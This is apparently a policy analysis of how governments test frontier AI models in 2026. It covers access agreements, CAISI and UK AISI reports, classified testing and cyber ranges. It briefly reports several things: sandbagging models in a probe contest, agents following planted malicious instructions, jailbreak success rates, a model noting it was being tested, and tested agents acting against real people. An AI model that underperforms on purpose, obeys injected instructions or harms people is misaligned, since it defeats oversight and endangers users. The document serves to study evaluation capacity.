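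Other industries already use most of these measures. Newer technical ideas include secure enclaves, which are protected hardware that could let evaluators run tests without seeing the weights. These tools must become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large models, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

Supervision can conflict with evaluators' need for secrecy. If the developer can read every query, it learns the test questions, and a future model might be trained on them. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and the European code bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Logging connections and operations but not their content would satisfy both sides in most cases, though it would also make it harder for the company to notice an evaluator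 misusing the model.

Classified tests are harder still, because a government is unlikely to send secret knowledge about weapons through a company's ordinary servers. The developer may instead have to bring the model to the government and accept some of the risk that remote access avoids.

### Does depth matter more than the number of agreements?

Testing through an API can miss almost all of a model's hidden knowledge, but one agreement with deep access is better than five without it only if the testing team can use that access. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Another group gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71% on the first try and all of them with several tries. The improvement came from the testers' skill. A government with full access to the weights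 but only the first group's software could have reported 5%.

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is a similar case. Early access helped the team understand how the product worked, but the team attacked the version OpenAI had already released. It succeeded because it had people who understood both ordinary computer security and the weaknesses of AI agents. Under the European code, evaluation teams should likewise combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. They should also have enough computing power, staff and engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that lower a score.

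Even skilled prompting cannot reveal an ability if the safeguards block every attempt, and the best input attack on the model with representation rerouting gained almost nothing. But the levels of access differ in how much skill and resources they require. Almost any competent evaluator can use a helpful-only model and full reasoning text on the first day. Fine-tuning takes computing power and people who can write correct examples of the dangerous task. Work on a model's internals takes specialists and, for now, often produces results they find hard to trust. In the sandbagging contest, the probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also raised false alarms, and the blue team could not tell which readings to believe.

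For a small institute with a week to test a model, turning the safeguards off is therefore probably more useful than getting the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a short window also makes extra documents less useful, because evaluators don't have time to read them. Output probabilities remain useful in a short window because they let evaluators reach a firm result on short questions with fewer queries.

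Depth also does nothing for models outside the agreement, so State B in the earlier example could still miss the most dangerous model.

Comparisons would improve if governments published the access level in each agreement, but the levels would soon have the same weakness as the count. A developer could grant AL3 to an institute that never fine-tunes anything, and both could announce it. What evaluators did with their access is harder to fake. For example, a report that compares a model's scores before and after fine-tuning is evidence that the institute had the access, and the time and people to use it.

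## Results kept confidential or classified

A report of that kind is evidence only if a government publishes it, and governments don't publish most of their test results. The main reasons are commercial confidentiality, hazardous content, classification and officials' choice not to publish. Outsiders can draw different conclusions from the lack of a published result depending on which reason applies.

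### Why results stay hidden

Commercial confidentiality protects the developer. An evaluator with an unreleased model may know when the company plans to launch it, how it compares with competitors' products and which attacks get past its safeguards. Freedom-of-information laws in the United States and Britain have exemptions for trade secrets and sensitive business information. The developer can lift this kind of secrecy at any time. Much of the information also becomes less sensitive with time, since the launch date becomes public at launch and a jailbreak is much less useful once the company has fixed it.

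Hazardous test content, such as a question about making a pathogen or a model's good answer to it, remains dangerous for years. The testers usually decide what to leave out, and they can often publish a score without the questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, describes its test of cyber safeguards fairly fully, including its use of 30 malicious requests and 30 public jailbreaks. It describes the biology test in two sentences, which explain that the test measures whether a model complies and in how much detail, but omit the number of questions and their subjects. The scores on both tests are public.

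Classification is a legal status for information whose release could damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see classified information, and leaking it can be a crime. The developer cannot declassify it, and the testers can do so only if one of them has that authority. For the classified cyber tests under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

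Officials may also decide against publishing a result that is unclassified, harmless and acceptable to the developer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would go on testing and working with other agencies. Whoever gives an instruction like this can withdraw it at any time. Here that probably means Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men in about April to co-manage CAISI, according to the report that Reuters relayed in October.

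Governments seldom explain why a particular result is missing, and several reasons can apply at once. All four could apply to a missing biology score for an unreleased model.

### What Britain withholds, anonymises and pools

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out on the day the joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was published that it included the American institute's biology results but not UK AISI's. Outsiders can still learn that UK AISI had biology tests ready and ran them in the time available, but they cannot judge how good those tests were. The most likely reason for the omission is hazardous content, although a score alone would have revealed little. The American institute had an easier decision because its biology questions came from a public benchmark.

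Britain has also published results without naming the models. In May 2024 the institute reported on five publicly available models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. They had answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, and several did about as well as people with doctoral training. The results were no use to a company choosing between the five products, but they revealed nearly as much about the institute's capacity as a report with names would have, because the size of the question set and the comparison with human experts are signs of capacity regardless of which models were tested. Without the names, however, readers often can't tell whether an institute had access to the newest models or only to older, weaker ones.

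Anonymous totals are also easy to misread. The business magazine Raconteur contrasted the institute's two named evaluations, of Sonnet and o1, with 22 anonymised models and 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, which exposed more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These figures closely match those from a 2025 competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the institute's support, in which members of the public wrote the attacks. The competition shows that the institute can help to organise a very large test, but it does not measure what the institute's own staff can do.

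The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from more than 30 models tested since 2023, which reveals changes that no single evaluation could. For instance, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The increase shows that better safeguards are possible and that the institute tested both models in the same way. Readers can't tell which company had the weak safeguards, or whether it has since improved them.

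Testing bodies sometimes disclose confidential work later, as a single figure. In 2026 UK AISI published what it called its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It put the gap at four to seven months, narrower than the six to ten months it had measured in internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025. The institute had therefore been tracking this gap privately for some time, although an observer relying on its publications would have concluded that it had only just started.

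### The published share of American evaluations

American institutes have published eight reports that assess particular models by name.

| Published | Model | Developer | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Yes, with UK AISI |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Yes, with UK AISI |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | No |
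| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | No, with UK AISI |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | No |

The table leaves out the Llama 3.1 pilot, which mainly tested procedures, and the security work that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves described. NIST's running list of CAISI's output omits the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, so even a careful count could miss a report.

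When CAISI gave its total of more than 40 evaluations on 5 May 2026, it had published five of its eight reports, or at most about 12% of the total. The total may cover only work under CAISI's agreements with developers, because the NIST announcement refers to "such evaluations" right after a sentence about those agreements. If so, three of the five reports don't count because they cover Chinese models, and the published share falls to at most two in 41, or about 5%. Neither figure can be updated, because CAISI has published three more reports since May but no new total.

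The total could represent very different amounts of work. Four days before the announcement, CAISI (2026) published a chart based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If running one model through a set of benchmarks counts as an evaluation, the models in that chart alone could account for most of the 40. If each evaluation involved building a new attack, as the work on ChatGPT Agent did, 40 would be a remarkable number for a small office.

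Publishing a low share of evaluations does not show that the unpublished ones are bad, and good published reports are only weak evidence of the quality of the rest. Suppose outsiders could read five of 41 evaluations, chosen at random, and all five were excellent. As many as 17 of the 41 could still have been poor, since there would be about a 6% chance of drawing none of those 17. CAISI's reports are also not a random sample. Both reports on unreleased models date from 2024, and every later report is about a Chinese model that was already public.

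This pattern complicates the usual account of the June 2026 pause. CAISI had published no separate report on an American model for almost 18 months before the pause, and its reports on Chinese models continued after it. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), so it can publish within nine days when officials let it. Because the Chinese assessments continued into the summer, ABC News's November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST's list also includes a new draft guide to uplift studies, open for comment until February 2027.

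Officials can also leave one topic out of a report they publish. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in a test in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no such results. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) objects to the omission, and the accompanying letter from Khanna (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, calls it a "refusal to publish" findings. CAISI might instead have stopped running the test. Either way, the change came before the June instruction, because the DeepSeek report was already out on 1 May.

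American models still appear as comparisons in the reports on Chinese models. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome vulnerabilities that CAISI and UK AISI also gave to Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. According to the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI reached the American models through cloud APIs with the outer filters off, and tested only versions that kept their training to refuse. Because the publicly available versions keep those filters on, this testing required some of the deeper access that CAISI says developers "frequently" provide.

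### Classified testing

Grading some of a model's answers requires classified information. If a chatbot describes a component of a nuclear weapon, a physicist without a clearance may find the description plausible, but only a weapons scientist can check it against a real design. Publishing which answers were right would confirm facts about weapons design to anyone who asked the model the same questions, so even the grades for individual answers may have to stay secret.

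The US Department of Energy and Anthropic have kept the results of their joint work confidential since February 2024. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and by late 2024 it had done so in a top-secret environment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, says that the company doesn't run its own nuclear tests or publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA shares only general measures and guidance with Anthropic.

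One product of this partnership is public. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter built with the NNSA and the national laboratories to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers. In a test on about 300 artificial prompts, the filter caught roughly 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. An outsider can infer that the government's experts understood the danger well enough to describe it to people without their clearances. But the filter is a safeguard, so its success rate does not measure how much Claude knows about weapons.

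CAISI can draw on similar knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members in November 2024 included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department and the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. They contribute expertise and facilities, and are supposed to carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming. Very few other governments could assemble such a group, and it may well be the largest American advantage in testing. Outsiders can see very little of that advantage because the taskforce's findings are not public, though its membership is.

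Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Anyone can see that the 2024 report on o1 gives two different scores for the same test, but only the few people with clearance could spot such an error in a classified report, and they may be the people who wrote it. Outsiders also can't see whether each agency responsible for a test contributes much. The Brennan Center notes that the cybersecurity agency CISA, one of three bodies responsible for the new classified cyber tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration. The tests could still be excellent if the NSA does most of the work.

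### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The rules of the American voluntary testing framework are secret, as are the results. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the measures the tests would use or the date when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

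Little is known about the contents of the White House framework for testing AI models beyond the June order's call for voluntary cyber tests. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that a White House official added only that talks on next steps were under way. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (Watson and Rinaldi, 2026) found that the government had still not published the framework.

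Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that large developers have a head start because they have read the unpublished rules, while most developers of open-source models have not. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the rules to be published. The secrecy affects testing capacity as well as fairness, because a small developer that doesn't know what the government wants to test can't prepare a suitable version of its model or plan its launch around the test.

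Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in November the National Cyber Director's office sent a letter declining to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

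There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret, because developers who knew the exact tasks and the score at which a model becomes "covered" could train a model to finish just below it. This reason doesn't apply to the timetable, the complaints procedure or the list of participating agencies. It is also hard to reconcile with giving large developers a preview, since they are the companies most likely to build a model near the threshold.

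### What developers' system cards add

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, a long document about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Some cards describe government tests that the government itself never published.

Developers vary greatly in how much they publish about government tests of their models. The Claude Opus 4 card records that the American and British institutes tested the model before release for catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, but gives none of their results. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives more detail. CAISI and UK AISI both tested the model's safeguards and its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. UK AISI found several ways around the model's refusals, including one that got past every layer of protection and that OpenAI was still fixing. The card has no capability scores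 from either institute. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers UK AISI's alignment tests, including the finding that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Google's November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 gives the least detail, mentioning that UK AISI had early access but not what the institute found.

These documents confirm at least two American pre-release evaluations, of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, that CAISI never reported on. They would raise the number of such tests known by name from two to four. System cards are good evidence that a test took place, since a company that invented one would risk the government denying it.

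The cards are weaker evidence of what a test found, because the tested company writes them, chooses which findings to include and is releasing a product the same day. Companies do sometimes publish bad news, as OpenAI did when it admitted an unfixed flaw, but readers can't know what else the institutes told the companies. If a card doesn't mention the government, there may have been no test, or the company may have chosen to leave out the results. Companies also can't publish results they never received, which include most of the NNSA's. When the tester also publishes, readers can compare the accounts, as they could in 2026 when UK AISI published its own cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

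### How much credit hidden work deserves

Defenders of secrecy can argue that it gives testers more access, because a company would share less, and share it later, if it expected every weakness to be made public. The most valuable tests may also be the ones whose results can't safely be published. Publishing a working attack before the company has fixed the weakness would help criminals, and naming the model that is best at planning a poisoning would tell them which one to use.

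Even if all of this is true, outsiders can't credit a government for tests they haven't seen. A country with an excellent classified programme would publish no more about it than a country with none. Marcus reports that Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, called rules known only to powerful officials and companies "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's aims, objects that businesses and outside researchers can't use unpublished results. Businesses used CAISI's published findings to avoid insecure Chinese models, and researchers built on those findings.

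Confidential or classified testing should count as unknown rather than zero. A lack of published results is mild evidence of a problem only when an institute could easily have published them and used to do so. That condition applies to CAISI's reports on released American models but not to the NNSA, which could hardly publish its results under any administration.

Governments could reveal much more about their testing capacity without revealing what they found. The easiest step would be to publish a register of completed evaluations, listing the model, the dates, the risks tested, the level of access and the agencies involved. Entries for unreleased models could wait until launch. CAISI could have compiled a register of its 40 evaluations when it announced the total. A register would show what counts as an evaluation and how many took place before release, and very little in it would help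 an attacker.

Redacted summaries would go further, but their value depends on who does the redacting, as the 132 blacked-out pages show. A useful summary would remove the questions and answers but keep the method, the number of attempts and the testers' confidence in the result. The British trends report comes close, although the institute itself chose to publish it and decided what to include.

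Members of the congressional intelligence committees already read classified reports that the public cannot see, and could question the testers in private. So far, Congress has mostly sent letters. Khanna gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to justify both the blocked reports and the removal of its web page about the May agreements. A letter can embarrass a department, but a subpoena or a condition on its budget would be harder to ignore. Few legislators could judge whether an evaluation was technically sound without expert staff or an auditor.

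The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances and often publishes a public version of a sensitive report. It could choose evaluations at random, so that officials could not show only their best work. If it drew ten of 41 and found all ten competent, the number that could plausibly be poor would fall from the 17 in the earlier example to about nine. The auditors would need someone who knows how to recognize a competent evaluation, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers, the institutes or firms that hope to be hired by either.

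## Tests run without an agreement, and the staff and money behind them

A government that tests an open-weight model can avoid most of this secrecy because it can publish the results without asking the developer. Most of CAISI's published reports on particular models are about Chinese open-weight models.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In its first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of these were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely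 to follow planted malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In December, CAISI described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The scores are more mixed than that description suggests. Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7% on one cyber benchmark, and both scored 40% on the other. Kimi scored 93.1% on one of the two mathematics tests, slightly above GPT-5.

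CAISI's 2026 reports describe its methods in more detail. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API, so the company could not log the questions. CAISI chose the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to serve to its customers, and reproduced two of the company's published scores to rule out faults in its set-up. The results still depended on elicitation, as the model scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

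CAISI's main finding about DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026, was that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI estimated this using item response theory, a method from school examinations, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas.

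It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to DeepSeek's level was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

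A single ability score hides large differences between subjects, as a selection of the results shows.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
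| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind it in hacking, although CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. The eight-month lag is an average and may not describe the model's position in any one subject, so a government worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the first row.

The choice of benchmarks affects the estimate as much as the arithmetic does. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it kept PortBench private so that no developer could train on it. Both steps are good practice and a strong reason to prefer CAISI's estimate, but keeping PortBench private also means outsiders can't check the scores.

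### Criticisms of the Chinese evaluations

One criticism is that an office has an incentive to choose unflattering comparisons when it is ordered to study a rival's products and answers to a minister who wants them to look bad. Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the September 2025 report by saying "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. One comparison open to this criticism is the first report's claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, which was based on a single American model that was 35% cheaper on average.

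CAISI's later reports suggest that it doesn't only want to discredit Chinese AI, because they include favorable findings it could have left out. In May 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it reported that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2, and that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

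CAISI's July tests compared the models' safeguards under unequal conditions. The American models ran behind the filters their developers use on the public versions. GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service, and CAISI acknowledged that tests through Z.ai's API might have gone differently. The comparison is fair for assessing misuse by criminals, who can download GLM-5.2's weights and avoid such filters, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to buy Z.ai's hosted product.

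The wording of a request also greatly affected the result. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. A report based only on the questions would have greatly overstated how well the safeguards work.

### How Britain measured the gap

UK AISI also tests open-weight models, and in July 2026 it estimated that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a simpler method than CAISI's. The testers scored each open model, looked for a leading closed model with a similar score, and counted the months between the two release dates.

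The comparison used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest need only a technical background, while the eight hardest usually call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a much higher limit on the text each model could process, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same older models as before.

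The second kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One was "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that the institutes also gave to Kimi K3. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier, so DeepSeek's gap behind the frontier on this range was probably more than seven months. The headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test but DeepSeek only on the short tasks.

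The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, both judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, and CAISI used its own benchmarks. This agreement is useful because the joint reports of 2024 gave little evidence that the two institutes would agree on a score. It makes the result less likely to depend on one institute's choice of tasks, though it doesn't prove that either set of tasks predicts real attacks.

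A gap measured in months can mislead, however, because it depends on when companies release models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, and two much stronger closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, followed in April. The gap would have been four months whether April's improvement was small or large. AISI warned that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will reach April's level. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

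None of the tests of the open models needed the developers' help. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again. The tests were also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, ten runs with each model would cost about $1,300 in total. However, few governments have a range like this one.

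### The Zero Energy range

UK AISI published the first results from Zero Energy, its hardest range, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way in.

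AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked with the American security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Experts considered how an attacker might approach the network and checked its defences, as a careful company would before putting a real network into use.

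The institute tested three OpenAI models on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 11 of 12, and an unrelated technical fault ended the other run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details some important limits of these results. The network had automated defences, but nobody was defending it while the models attacked. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake that the design reviews had not prevented also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. AISI disclosed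 the mistake and plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

Owning a range like this is good evidence of testing capacity, since very few governments could have produced one. It takes people who can design a realistic network, specialists who know how attackers think, and a secure place to run it. AISI had outside help with some of this. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps advertises hosting and both ready-made and custom networks, and quotes AISI thanking it for building ranges used in AISI's earlier research. Another government could buy much of the same service, though the NCSC's advice would be harder to buy.

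Zero Energy also became too easy almost at once. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once a model succeeds in every run, AISI can still use the range to test whether a later model is faster or cheaper, but not whether it could break into a better-defended network. The range is therefore stronger evidence of AISI's testing capacity if AISI can replace it quickly.

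### How AISI obtained the OpenAI models

Zero Energy depended on OpenAI's cooperation. According to Constantin, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI confirmed to *The Guardian* that AISI had tested the model before its release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that AISI also ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't switch these off, so AISI needed OpenAI's help even with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for months.

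It is unclear whether this access was based on the memorandum OpenAI signed with the British government in July 2025 or on a less formal arrangement. UK AISI has described its security work with OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration.

AISI almost certainly ran several copies of the network at once, because twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days one after another and it had the model for about four. An institute with a single copy could not have finished the runs in that time.

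### What a government can't test without an agreement

The main limit of testing without an agreement is timing. A government can normally pay for access to a closed model only after its release, when the model is already in use and its safeguards are on.

Testers usually start evaluating open-weight models after the weights are published, when nobody can recall the copies. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because the British and American institutes assessed it while Moonshot still offered it only as a hosted service. But TechInformed reports that the hosting arrangement limited them to some of their tests, and that their overall estimate of the model's ability relied on a single benchmark. Running the model on their own servers would have solved this problem, but they could have done that only once the weights were public.

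People who defend computer networks can still use tests run without an agreement as a warning, and businesses can use them to learn which models are easy to hijack. But these tests come too late for a developer to fix a model before anyone uses it.

Even comparisons with the frontier depend partly on cooperation. A government with no agreements could have tested GLM-5.2 as thoroughly as CAISI did, but it could not have had the American models' outer filters switched off. Those models would probably have refused some tasks and scored lower, making GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it was.

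### Staff, money and computing power

Staff and budget might seem a better measure of a government's testing capacity than its agreements, and Britain's first year supports this idea. In June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024, the institute had signed no agreements with developers, but it had more than 30 technical researchers, had tested a frontier model before its release, and had built AI agents that ranked among the top three on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants.

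The table compares five institutes. The figures come from different years, so they give only a rough idea of each institute's size. A dash marks an unknown figure.

| Institute | Developers with agreements | Staff | Money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 5 | — | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | Cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips; number unknown |
| UK AISI | 3, or 4 with Microsoft | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 | Priority on a national resource that includes Isambard-AI |
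| EU AI Office | 0 | More than 125 in 2025, many not technical | — | — |
| Singapore | — | — | S$50 million for its host centre in 2022 | — |
| Japan | 1 | About 200 planned | — | — |

Congress set the American figure when the institute was new. The British sum was initial funding for the Frontier AI Taskforce, not an annual budget. The European Commission's staff figure covers the whole AI Office, which also writes guidance, enforces the AI Act and promotes the use of AI. Singapore's money went to its Digital Trust Centre, which the government named as its AI safety institute two years later. In December 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for the Japanese institute to double its staff and eventually match Britain's, at about 200. Japan's only agreement is a memorandum of cooperation that Anthropic signed with the institute in October 2025.

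Britain's count depends on whether it includes the collaboration with Microsoft that UK AISI announced in May 2026. The collaboration covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so there is as much reason to count it as to count some of the memorandums.

The United States and Britain have the most agreements, and both have the money, computing power or expert help to run demanding tests. Which of the two is ahead depends on the measure. CAISI has more agreements. Britain started with a much larger sum, though that money was meant to last longer than the single year the American figure covers. The work published in 2026 doesn't show which is ahead either, because Britain has produced the harder cyber range and CAISI the broader comparison of models.

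The measures differ more sharply for the other institutes. The EU's AI Office has no agreements but a large staff, some of whom ran cyber tests in the joint exercise of July 2025. Singapore ran that exercise's tests of fraud and data leaks in every language, which required no agreement with a developer. Japan has an agreement with a leading developer but no recorded model runs in the exercise. Japan would therefore rank above the EU by number of agreements but below it by recorded testing in that exercise.

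Staff numbers and budgets leave out help borrowed from other institutions. That help is a large part of American capacity, because CAISI can call on the NSA and the national laboratories without paying for them from its own budget. Britain's figures likewise leave out the NCSC. A headcount also gives a lawyer and a hacking expert equal weight, so the AI Office's 125 people may include fewer evaluators than AISI's 30. Governments can aim for a headcount as easily as for a number of agreements, and Japan could reach 200 staff without hiring anyone who can tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a faulty test.

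Spending on computing power is also a poor guide to testing capacity. At the typical cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy range would have come to about $2,000 in model usage. The five months of expert work behind the range must have cost far more. Computing power matters more when an institute fine-tunes a model or runs a very large one on its own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Many other tests are limited by the time of the few people who can write a task that the next model won't solve on its first attempt.

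## What happened when access or testing was interrupted in 2026

At the end of July 2026, UK AISI temporarily stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations because AI agents it was testing had acted against real people. In September it also temporarily lost access to new models, when Anthropic launched one without giving it to the institute and the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back. Britain could test less during these interruptions, so a good indicator of its testing capacity should have fallen, but the number of its agreements with developers did not change.

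The evidence that the agreements survived is indirect. Neither the government nor any developer announced that an agreement had ended. The institute wrote in August that it was still working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 12 October AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to its three years of testing "in partnership with industry". Withholding a model also does not necessarily breach a non-binding memorandum, and most of the work covered by the memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI could continue without new models. A count of developers with British agreements on any day from July to October would have included three, or four including Microsoft.

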